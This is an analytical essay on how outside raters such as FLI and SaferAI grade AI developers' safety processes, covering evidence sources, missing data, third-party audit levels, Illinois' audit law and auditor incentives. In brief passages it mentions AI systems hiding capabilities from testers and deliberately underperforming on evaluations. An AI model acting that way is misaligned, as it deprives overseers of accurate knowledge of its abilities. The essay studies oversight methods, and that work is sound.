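# Rating AI developers' safety processes from qualitative evidence when failures are rare

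## What these ratings claim and why they are hard to test

Several organisations publish grades for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They look mostly at how a company manages risk: which dangers it tests its models for, what it has promised to do if a test goes badly, who can stop a release. Such a grade is a process rating, meaning a grade for how an organisation manages risk, as opposed to a count of the harm it has caused. One of the raters is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts read evidence on nine developers and graded them on the scale that American schools use, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Nobody got more than a C+. Here are the scores, next to those from the previous edition,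 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
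| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

(FLI's July tables give OpenAI a C, while one passage of its text has a C+. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02.)

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't say what a C+ means for the chance that a developer will have a serious failure next year. The closest it comes is the scale it gave reviewers for one of the six areas they graded, the testing of models for dangerous abilities. On that scale, a C means partial assessments with "serious harms mostly controlled" and a B means robust assessments with serious harms "well-controlled", so a C+ falls somewhere between. The scale includes no probability or time period, and it leaves reviewers to decide what counts as "serious". One reviewer could give a C+ with a 1% yearly chance of disaster in mind and another with 20% in mind, and both would have followed the instructions.

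### Description, ranking and forecast

People who publish or quote a developer's grade may be making any of three claims. They may be describing which practices the developer has and lacks, ranking it as safer than another developer, or forecasting that its chance of a serious failure in a year is about *p*. Because the same grade can be used for all three, people can easily move from one claim to another without noticing that they have no new evidence.

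A rating that only describes a developer's safety process needs the least support, because someone only has to examine the evidence and let others check the assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The paper gives the passage relied on and the reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a sceptic can check and dispute them individually.

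They also acknowledge that a description covers little. They scored whether a commitment exists, so a developer can earn a good mark for setting danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch anything before release. They did not score whether companies keep their commitments. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a developer has published a commitment to do X, which is weaker than the claim that it does X. FLI has a similar limitation. It draws on news reports and a company survey as well as policies, but it concedes that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

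FLI wrote that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". For that ranking to be true in the sense most readers will take it, the practices on the list have to reduce harm, the important ones have to count for more than the trivial ones, and the developers have to face comparable opportunity for something to go wrong. The last condition is doubtful here. FLI kept DeepSeek in the index although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when FLI chose the companies. A careless developer with a middling model may well do less damage in a given year than a careful developer with the most powerful one. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises it for releasing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, and so letting customers decide which safety controls to build in. Whether or not this is a good defence,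 the difference makes it hard to place companies that release their weights and companies that don't on one scale of safety.

Rankings can conflict even when the descriptions behind them are compatible. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a percentage point above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while FLI puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at explicit commitments in frameworks, while FLI also counts things like research output and model cards, and they conclude that the assessments complement each other. The assessments do complement each other as descriptions, but they conflict if used to judge which company is safer. Only evidence about harm, not more reading of frameworks, could show which judgment is right.

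A forecast is the hardest claim to support, because it must give each developer's level of risk as well as their ranking. If developer A has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year and developer B has 2%, B is twice as risky as A. The same is true if the chances are 10% and 20%, but a government would be right to treat the two cases very differently. Neither FLI nor SaferAI publishes a figure of this kind. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could make a substantial safety improvement by copying each other's best commitments, but they state a condition: "Assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The assumption is sensible and they are right to flag it, but whether it holds is the main question that needs testing.

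The FLI index's headline finding, that no developer scored above a C+, is also about the level of the grades rather than the order of the developers. FLI told its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. A less worried panel might have ranked the developers in the same order but given each a grade one letter higher. The panel may still be right, but the ranking isn't evidence that the grades are at the right level.

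The two-page summary that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published with its index gives the aim as making safety practices "visible and comparable" and so putting reputational pressure on companies. FLI doesn't present its grades as forecasts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also told business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. But some readers want to use the grades to estimate financial losses. Stelling and colleagues list investors who want to know their exposure to AI risks and firms that may inherit liability from the models they build on. To estimate those losses, they need something close to *p*.

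### Process evidence and outcome evidence

Testing a ranking or a forecast means comparing grades with what happened afterwards, and that takes a few terms. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process evidence | Material on how a developer manages risk | A policy that promises outside testing before every release |
| Outcome evidence | Material on harm that did or did not happen | A confirmed theft of a model's weights |
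| Failure | The outcome that a rating should warn of, with type and severity fixed in advance | A cyberattack by a developer's model that costs victims over $100 million |
| Company-year | One developer over one year | Developer A in 2026 |
| Label | The record that a given developer did or did not have a failure in a given period | "Developer A, 2026: no failure" |
| Base rate | The share of company-years with a failure, before anyone knows anything about the developer | Two failures in 100 company-years, or 2% |
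| Reliability | The degree to which different raters, or the same rater twice, give the same score to the same evidence | Two reviewers read one framework and both give it a C |
| Predictive validity | The degree to which earlier scores match later failures | Developers with an F in 2026 fail more often in 2027 than those with a C |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 company-years with a forecast of 5%, about five end in failure |

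A rating can have some of the properties at the bottom of the table without the others. Seven reviewers could agree on every grade, and so be perfectly reliable, because they share a mistaken belief about what prevents accidents. A rating could rank developers correctly, and so have predictive validity, while the probabilities attached to it are ten times too low. Roughly, a description needs reliability, a ranking also needs predictive validity, and a forecast needs both as well as calibration.

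In practice, raters mix process and outcome evidence. FLI says its "Current Harms" area covers demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes. Developers are scored on nine items, called indicators, in this area. Four are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks that researchers run on a model. Three concern protections: whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, whether the developer watermarks the model's output, and how the developer treats users' data. One is about military work. Only the last, new in 2026, covers the record of serious incidents, and it also covers how well the company responded.

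A benchmark measures how a model performs on a test, which may or may not track harm to people. In the index, the models from xAI and Google DeepMind both scored 0.57 on TrustLLM, a benchmark that covers areas such as truthfulness, privacy and fairness. On a set of safety tests from the Center for AI Safety, where lower is better, xAI's model scored 47.1 and Google DeepMind's scored 57.7. The reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a C in this area and xAI an F. The criticism of xAI that FLI reports concerns what people had reportedly done with Grok in the real world, including mass-producing sexual images of children. Other indicators also fed into the grades, so the gap can't be attributed to this reported misuse alone, but a reader with only the benchmarks would have been unlikely to guess which company would get the F. FLI itself says that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents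 probably understates the true extent of harm.

### Twenty-seven company-years

These ratings are hard to check against actual failures because there are so few failures. Watching nine developers for three years gives 9 × 3 = 27 company-years. If the base rate of serious failure is 2% per company-year, the expected number of failures is 27 × 0.02, or about half of one. Even at an alarming base rate of 10%, it is only 2.7.

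By comparison, a lender that grades its borrowers can check those grades against many defaults. If it has 5,000 borrowers and about 2% default each year, it will see about 300 defaults in three years, or 15,000 borrower-years. If it sorts the borrowers into five equal grades, each grade covers 3,000 borrower-years, and it might find 15 defaults in the best grade and 150 in the worst. Those 15 defaults are a rate of 0.5% a year, which the lender can compare with the rate it predicted for that grade.

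Now try the same with AI developers. The July grades fall neatly into three groups: three developers with some kind of C, three with some kind of D, and three with an F. Three years of watching gives nine company-years per group. Suppose the grades are excellent and the true yearly rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. The expected numbers of failures are then 0.45, 0.9 and 1.8. One unlucky year at one C developer could make a very good rating look useless, and a run of luck could make a useless one look very good. (How much anyone can infer from counts this small, including a count of zero, is a question for confidence bounds.)

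Even 27 is too high. The Future of Life Institute graded six developers in November 2024, seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026, and its home page still listed the July edition as the recent one in early December 2026. Multiplying the number of developers in each edition by the time it was the latest, then adding the results, gives a little over 15 company-years. These aren't 15 independent observations, because they come from the same handful of firms, which compete with each other, and a new way of attacking one firm's models may work on the others' in the same month.

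A rater can get more labels by counting less severe events as failures, and 2026 had many of these, including wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots. But this tests the rating against a different kind of failure, since a company that is bad at protecting vulnerable teenagers is not necessarily bad at keeping a dangerous model contained.

### Why raters do not wait

Stelling and colleagues give the main reason not to wait decades for more data on failures. Airlines and nuclear operators built up their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help or a system that escapes human control, could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to apply the lesson. Stelling and colleagues add that capabilities can jump before safeguards exist, and that an AI system might hide what it can do from the people testing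 it.

I find no way around that argument for acting early, but it cuts into the case for trusting the grades.

SaferAI took its criteria from industries like aviation and nuclear power, where people learned from decades of accidents which practices were worth having. Nobody has had the chance to find out whether those practices have the same effect at an AI developer.

The other reason is that developers change faster than outcomes accumulate. In the seven months between FLI's last two editions, DeepSeek's score fell by more than half, xAI's fell by nearly as much, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Some of that movement may come from changes in the rating process, since FLI added two indicators and a panel member, and xAI did not return the survey for the first time. But the developers changed too. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which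 Anthropic replaced in February 2026. FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold. FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29 under which outside parties would assess their safety practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*. By the time of a failure in 2028, a company graded in July 2026 may have rewritten its policies several times, so the grade may no longer describe the company that failed.

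The raters also want the companies to change. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now answer it, when at first hardly any were interested. He is describing his own project, but if he is right, the grades are even harder to test. A developer that gets an F, fixes its worst problems and then has no failure will have the same record as a developer whose F was a mistake: a bad grade followed by a good outcome.

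## The evidence raters can see

Because raters can't wait for failures, they grade what developers publish and what other people find out. These sources differ in how easily a developer can look good without doing the work. A few people can write an impressive policy in a month, but if staff didn't follow it, getting an outside auditor to confirm from internal records that they did is much harder. The sources below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

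### Published frameworks

A safety framework shows what a developer has told the public to expect. Raters can compare versions to see where a promise got weaker, and mark down vague wording. Stelling and colleagues give "we will" more credit than "we may consider", because a company that says only that it may consider pausing has promised almost nothing.

SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents. The newer ratings cover only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and would score higher just for that. The raters also worried about giving companies credit for things they did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangers that nobody had listed in advance. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.

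Stelling and colleagues admit that a developer may do good work that its framework doesn't describe, and so score below a worse developer with better paperwork. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score still means that the framework describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of using the score to describe a framework, but not of using it to rank developers.

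They also admit an opposite gap, that developers may not keep their commitments, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. According to a footnote, xAI's draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out, so someone who read only that version would not know that a model had exceeded them.

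Outsiders noticed the missing model card because xAI had promised to publish something. They can't directly see whether a company has broken a promise to restrict a model internally, so the broken promises we know about are probably skewed toward promises to publish. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but someone has to discover the violation first, and Stelling and colleagues say the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

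### System cards

System cards, also called model cards, are better evidence than promises because they report tests that a developer has already run, and outsiders can repeat some of those tests on the released model.

The developer still chooses what to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were assessing the leading developers as of December 2025. It found that system cards often leave out the methods behind a result and sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. A reader can't tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

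Even an honest result can mislead. If a card reports that a model failed to write a working cyberattack, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. Misuse can also become easier after the tests if the developer gives the same model a new tool, loosens a filter or rewrites its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues say that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risks.

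### Company surveys

Surveys are only slightly harder to fake than system cards. The company is still describing itself, but someone else picks the questions. On April 20, 2026, FLI emailed developers 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing rules, testing before release and internal use of models. It also asked whether outside testers had financial or other ties to the developer.

Five of the nine developers answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

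The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the index. Their scores average 1.83, against 0.58 for the other four. Careful companies may well be more willing to answer questions about safety, but answering may also have raised the scores, because it gives reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have and FLI counts taking part as one of its 37 indicators. The published grades don't show how much of the difference comes from answering. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, and the survey could easily explain that margin.

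FLI cannot verify what companies tell it, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes, so a developer that lied convincingly on the survey would probably get a better rating than one that left it blank.

### What silence means

A developer that has published nothing about a practice may lack the practice or may just not have disclosed it. FLI acknowledges that it struggles to tell the two apart. Silence is stronger evidence that a developer lacks a practice when developers that have the practice usually disclose it.

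A developer's silence about a safety practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when most developers that have it say so publicly. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have a practice, and those without it never claim to have it. If 40 of the 50 disclose it, 60 developers are silent, and 10 of them (17%) have the practice. If only 10 disclose it, 90 are silent, and 40 of them (44%) have it. Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, resemble the first case because companies have good reason to advertise them, so silence about a bug bounty probably means there isn't one. The protection of model weights against theft resembles the second case. A company may have good reasons to keep the details secret, so its silence is much weaker evidence that the protection is missing.

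A rater still has to enter something for an item when the developer has published no evidence on it. Suppose an index has ten items worth ten points each. Developer A gives evidence on all ten and earns 60 points. Developer B gives evidence on five, earns 40 of the 50 points available for those, and publishes nothing on the other five.

| Treatment of missing items | Developer A | Developer B | Who leads |
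|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 60% | 40% | A |
| Leave blank and average the rest | 60% | 80% | B |
| Give a range | 60% | 40% to 90% | Unclear |

Scoring undisclosed items as zero rewards disclosure and is easy to explain, but it treats a secret practice as an absent one. Leaving them blank avoids this problem but lets a developer raise its average by hiding whatever it does badly. Of the three options, a range of scores best reflects what raters don't know. The bottom of the range assumes that the developer does nothing on the missing items, and the top assumes that it does them all perfectly. A range is less useful to readers who want to rank developers.

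Stelling and colleagues give 0% to any item that a framework doesn't mention. But they leave out companies with no framework, including six that had pledged to publish one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and hadn't. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) are among the six. So Cohere ranks last in the table, below companies that published a little more, while companies that published no framework don't appear in it.

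Among the companies without a framework, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F in the part of FLI's index that covers frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. FLI gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation and says the ratings of the Chinese companies without frameworks largely reflect that regulatory environment. The reviewers seem to have inferred some of what these companies do from what the law expects of them. That is a reasonable guess, but legal expectations are a different kind of evidence from a company's own policy.

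Evidence about some practices is missing across the whole industry. FLI says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, so it built its indicators around things it could observe. This applies the "leave blank" treatment to every company. It keeps the comparison simple but ignores a practice that could matter more than several of the 37 indicators.

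Zero is the right score for a missing item if the rating describes disclosure. A range of scores is better if the rating ranks developers by safety, and raters should narrow that range only where they can explain why a developer's silence is evidence about its safety.

### Journalists and insiders

Journalism and leaks are harder to fake than any of the evidence above because a developer doesn't write its own news coverage. They can also show the difference between a policy and how managers apply it. Meta's whistleblowing policy, as written, got reasonable marks in the July index, but FLI reports that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a person from criticising the company in public.

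This evidence is easier to suppress than to fake. A company with no embarrassing stories may have behaved well, or it may have frightened its staff into keeping quiet. Reporters also probably pay more attention to famous companies and to those whose employees they can reach, so a rater who counts bad stories will partly be measuring press attention.

Raters sometimes see an accusation and a denial and have no way to determine which is true. The US government alleges that leading Chinese developers have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. FLI reports both sides, and its reviewers had to decide how much weight to give each.

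Reviewers may also know things that aren't in the file. Brundage and colleagues think the experts who grade for FLI probably draw on private knowledge of the companies. This could make the grades more accurate, since people in a small field hear about things that companies don't publish. It also means that readers can't trace a grade back to its evidence, and that a company's score may depend on whom the reviewers happen to know.

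### Outside testing

Outside testing of a model can produce evidence that a developer can't fake by writing a better policy. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

Most testers, however, get the same access as an ordinary customer, entering prompts and reading the outputs. They may not know how the model was trained, and they can't easily tell whether it is deliberately performing badly. They tend to look at a few dangers, mainly biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception by the model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in their review that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of any leading developer's safety culture.

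Coverage is also limited. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of evaluation, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Three of the nine developers in the July index are Chinese, so a rater who relied on such tests could have no results for a third of the developers.

Testers also depend on developers for continued access. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, often in confidential contracts, so a tester who publishes a damaging finding may lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe this as implicit pressure and don't show that any particular tester gave in to it. Still, a favourable report is weaker evidence if the tester couldn't risk writing an unfavourable one.

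### Audits with access to internal records

Auditors can read evidence that the public can't, such as test logs and the minutes of release decisions. Audits vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. Two of SaferAI's raters and one of FLI's reviewers are among the paper's many authors, so some of the people who grade companies from the outside are also calling for access to internal evidence.

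| Level | Access | What the auditor assumes | Confidence | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, including versions with safety filters off; some internal documents and interviews | What the company says is largely true | Can catch glaring problems | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; partial access to the workings of key models, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several teams | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Can catch negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
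| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Can catch most concealment | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Can catch deliberate deception by a determined company | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

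The paper's dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon, and it describes both dates as uncertain. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the levels above several million a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for the two gaps that SaferAI admits. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's word for most things and can't detect a difference between the company's documents and its practice. An AAL-2 auditor can rerun a sample of the company's own tests and read the records of a release to see whether staff followed the policy. They could also find good work that the company never published. A developer's claim to have been audited is therefore weak unless the developer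 also gives the level.

Existing audits are near the bottom of this scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In another review, METR read the full version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the developer's redactions were reasonable. This check is limited, but outside readers can't do it themselves, because they can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a dangerous recipe or an embarrassing test result.

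An audit can also reach the wrong conclusion about a company even if it is right about what the auditor examined. The auditor may study the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions. Or the public product may have excellent protections while the servers storing the model's weights do not. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading developers. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies. They also want auditors to specify that their conclusions lapse when the system changes.

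They also propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as accounting standards already allow. Refusing a direct and reasonable request is better evidence of a problem than leaving a topic out of a policy, because the company may never have thought about that topic.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Until now, developers have chosen whether to let auditors in. Senate Bill 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on July 6, 2026, makes Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first falls under the requirement, whichever is later.

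The auditor will look at whether the developer has complied and at its internal controls, the procedures meant to make staff follow the rules. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), adds that a developer must both publish a framework and implement it. A compliance audit should therefore help with the problem of unkept promises that SaferAI raised. Raters who now have to guess whether a company followed its own policy would have an auditor's opinion.

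Raters would learn less about whether the policy was any good, since a developer could pass by fully following a weak framework. The audits may also reveal little about undocumented good practice, since an auditor checking compliance has little reason to look for it. Raters won't see everything the auditor sees. The law includes rules for publishing audit results, but it exempts some information from public records requests.

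The developer hires and pays the auditor, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The auditor must get access to the materials it needs, can have no other financial interest in the developer, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, and there is good evidence that helps show whether they are enough.

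### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The safeguards looked strong: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of changing the incentives.

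Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, of which a random 233 came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these 233 plants. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit on average, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

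The researchers also ordered repeat checks at a sample of plants under the old system to compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. They found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just under it. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

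Six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Ideally, better information from AI audits would likewise lead companies to behave better.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from who paid. Random assignment, higher fees, repeat checks and bonuses may each have mattered, and the researchers think they reinforced one another. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. A second team could rerun an AI developer's tests much as it can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument. One difference is that no instrument can measure whether an AI developer's managers take bad news seriously.

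Under Gujarat's old system, a plant could put pressure on its auditor without tying the fee to a clean report. It could hire someone else next time, and auditors knew that a reputation for leniency brought in work. This matters for Illinois because a ban on fees that depend on results doesn't remove that incentive as long as the developer picks the auditor. The pressure may be stronger in AI, where a few developers would supply most of the work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

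Credit rating has a similar problem. Under the issuer-pays model, the company that sells a bond pays an agency to grade how likely the company is to repay, while the investors who rely on the grade pay nothing. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the grades that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The grades differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied a single agency's ratings of packages of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

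In AI, the counterpart to an investor who pays for ratings is an insurer that covers a developer's losses. It wants to know the real risk and could pay for the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues discuss this option along with regulator-run funds and industry levies, but they don't recommend one yet because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They do require someone other than the audited company to pay at the higher assurance levels, from AAL-3 upward. An Illinois audit that the developer pays for would therefore fall short of AAL-3, however many records the auditor reads.

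## Turning documents into scores

After gathering the evidence, a rater has to decide how many points a paragraph of policy earns and how much weight to give it. SaferAI splits each framework into 65 small judgments and combines them with a fixed formula, while FLI asks experts to read a long file and give a grade. Both methods involve choices that can change which developer ranks first.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

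SaferAI sorts its criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a developer works out what could go wrong. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which test results should make it act. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

For each criterion, a researcher picks one of seven levels. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial coverage and 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps. The top levels are 75%, 90% and 100%, where 100% means the practice meets the highest possible standard. Stelling and colleagues put smaller steps at the ends of the scale because they think distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling policies. One researcher scored the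 first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything.

Amazon's score for covering known risks shows how this works. SaferAI wants a framework to deal with cyberattacks, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with manipulation, and with loss of control over AI systems. Amazon wrote that its thresholds describe "model capabilities within specified risk domains that could cause severe public safety risks", and named three domains: CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research. Stelling and colleagues gave this 25%, because Amazon left out risks such as persuasion and loss of control. That 25% then feeds into the total:

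| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | A researcher's judgment | 25% |
| Average with the score for justifying omissions | (25 + 0) / 2 | 13% |
| Add the search for unknown risks (10%) and risk modelling (11%) | 0.4 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 11 | 11% |
| Average with the other three dimensions | (11 + 16 + 23 + 21) / 4 | 18% |

Amazon scored zero in the second row because it gave no reason for its omissions, so it lost marks twice for leaving out risks. Coverage alone makes up 5% of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If Amazon had matched Google DeepMind's 75% for coverage, its total would have risen by 2.5 points to about 20%, level with Google DeepMind's total.

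The published rationale also seems to contain a mistake. The reviewers credited Amazon with covering CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, then listed nuclear and radiological risks among those it had missed. Correcting this might not change the 25%, since manipulation and loss of control would still be missing. But publishing the reasons for every score lets outsiders find and dispute apparent errors like this one.

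Here are the results for all twelve developers:

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
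| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. A developer that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would get 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. They set the bar deliberately high, so a score of 34% doesn't mean a developer does a third of what it reasonably could. Some gaps are still striking. No developer got more than 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and none stated the probability of a catastrophe it would accept.

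G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. The help may have made the framework better, but working with the examiner also gives a developer a better idea of what the examiner looks for.

SaferAI's scores in the table can't be compared with its first ones. In October 2024 it graded six companies out of 5, and TIME reported that Anthropic led with 2.2 while xAI got 0. By July 2025, SaferAI was using 65 criteria and a percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic's 2.2 equals 44%, ten points above its score in the table, but in 2024 SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the table is a better guide to the method than to where the developers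 stand now.

### Weights inside the formula

The four dimensions count equally, so criteria count for less on average in a dimension that has more of them. Risk identification has nine criteria and governance has twenty, so an average identification criterion is worth 2.8% of the total and an average governance criterion is worth 1.25%.

The largest and smallest weights are much further apart. Covering the known risks is worth 5% of the total score, a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25%, and a promise not to interfere with what outside testers report is worth 0.19%. All twelve developers scored zero on that promise.

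Stelling and colleagues say they set the weights by their own assessment of importance. Some such judgment is unavoidable, because nobody has a record of failures to fit the weights to. But it is hard to see why a list of known risks should count about 27 times as much as letting testers report honestly, particularly for readers who rely on those testers.

### The rubric of Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung

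An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), used fewer and broader criteria. It has seven, each graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Two concern effectiveness: whether there is good reason to think the framework would keep risks acceptable if followed, and whether it would keep working as circumstances change. Three concern adherence: whether the commitments are feasible, whether staff will comply, and whether the people responsible have the power and resources to act. The last two are transparency and outside scrutiny. The rubric also includes 21 indicators to help graders apply the criteria.

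The three researchers didn't grade anyone themselves, but they suggested that others could apply the rubric through a survey, an audit or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see each other's reasoning and then grade again.

Stelling and colleagues object that a broad criterion such as robustness doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. They expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but they haven't tested this. There is reason to doubt it, because SaferAI gives credit even for a danger threshold that is far too high, while a grader using the 2024 rubric would have to consider whether the threshold was likely to work, and should mark it down. However, low scores under the 2024 rubric are harder to defend, because a grader can usually point to a missing sentence more easily than prove that a policy isn't credible.

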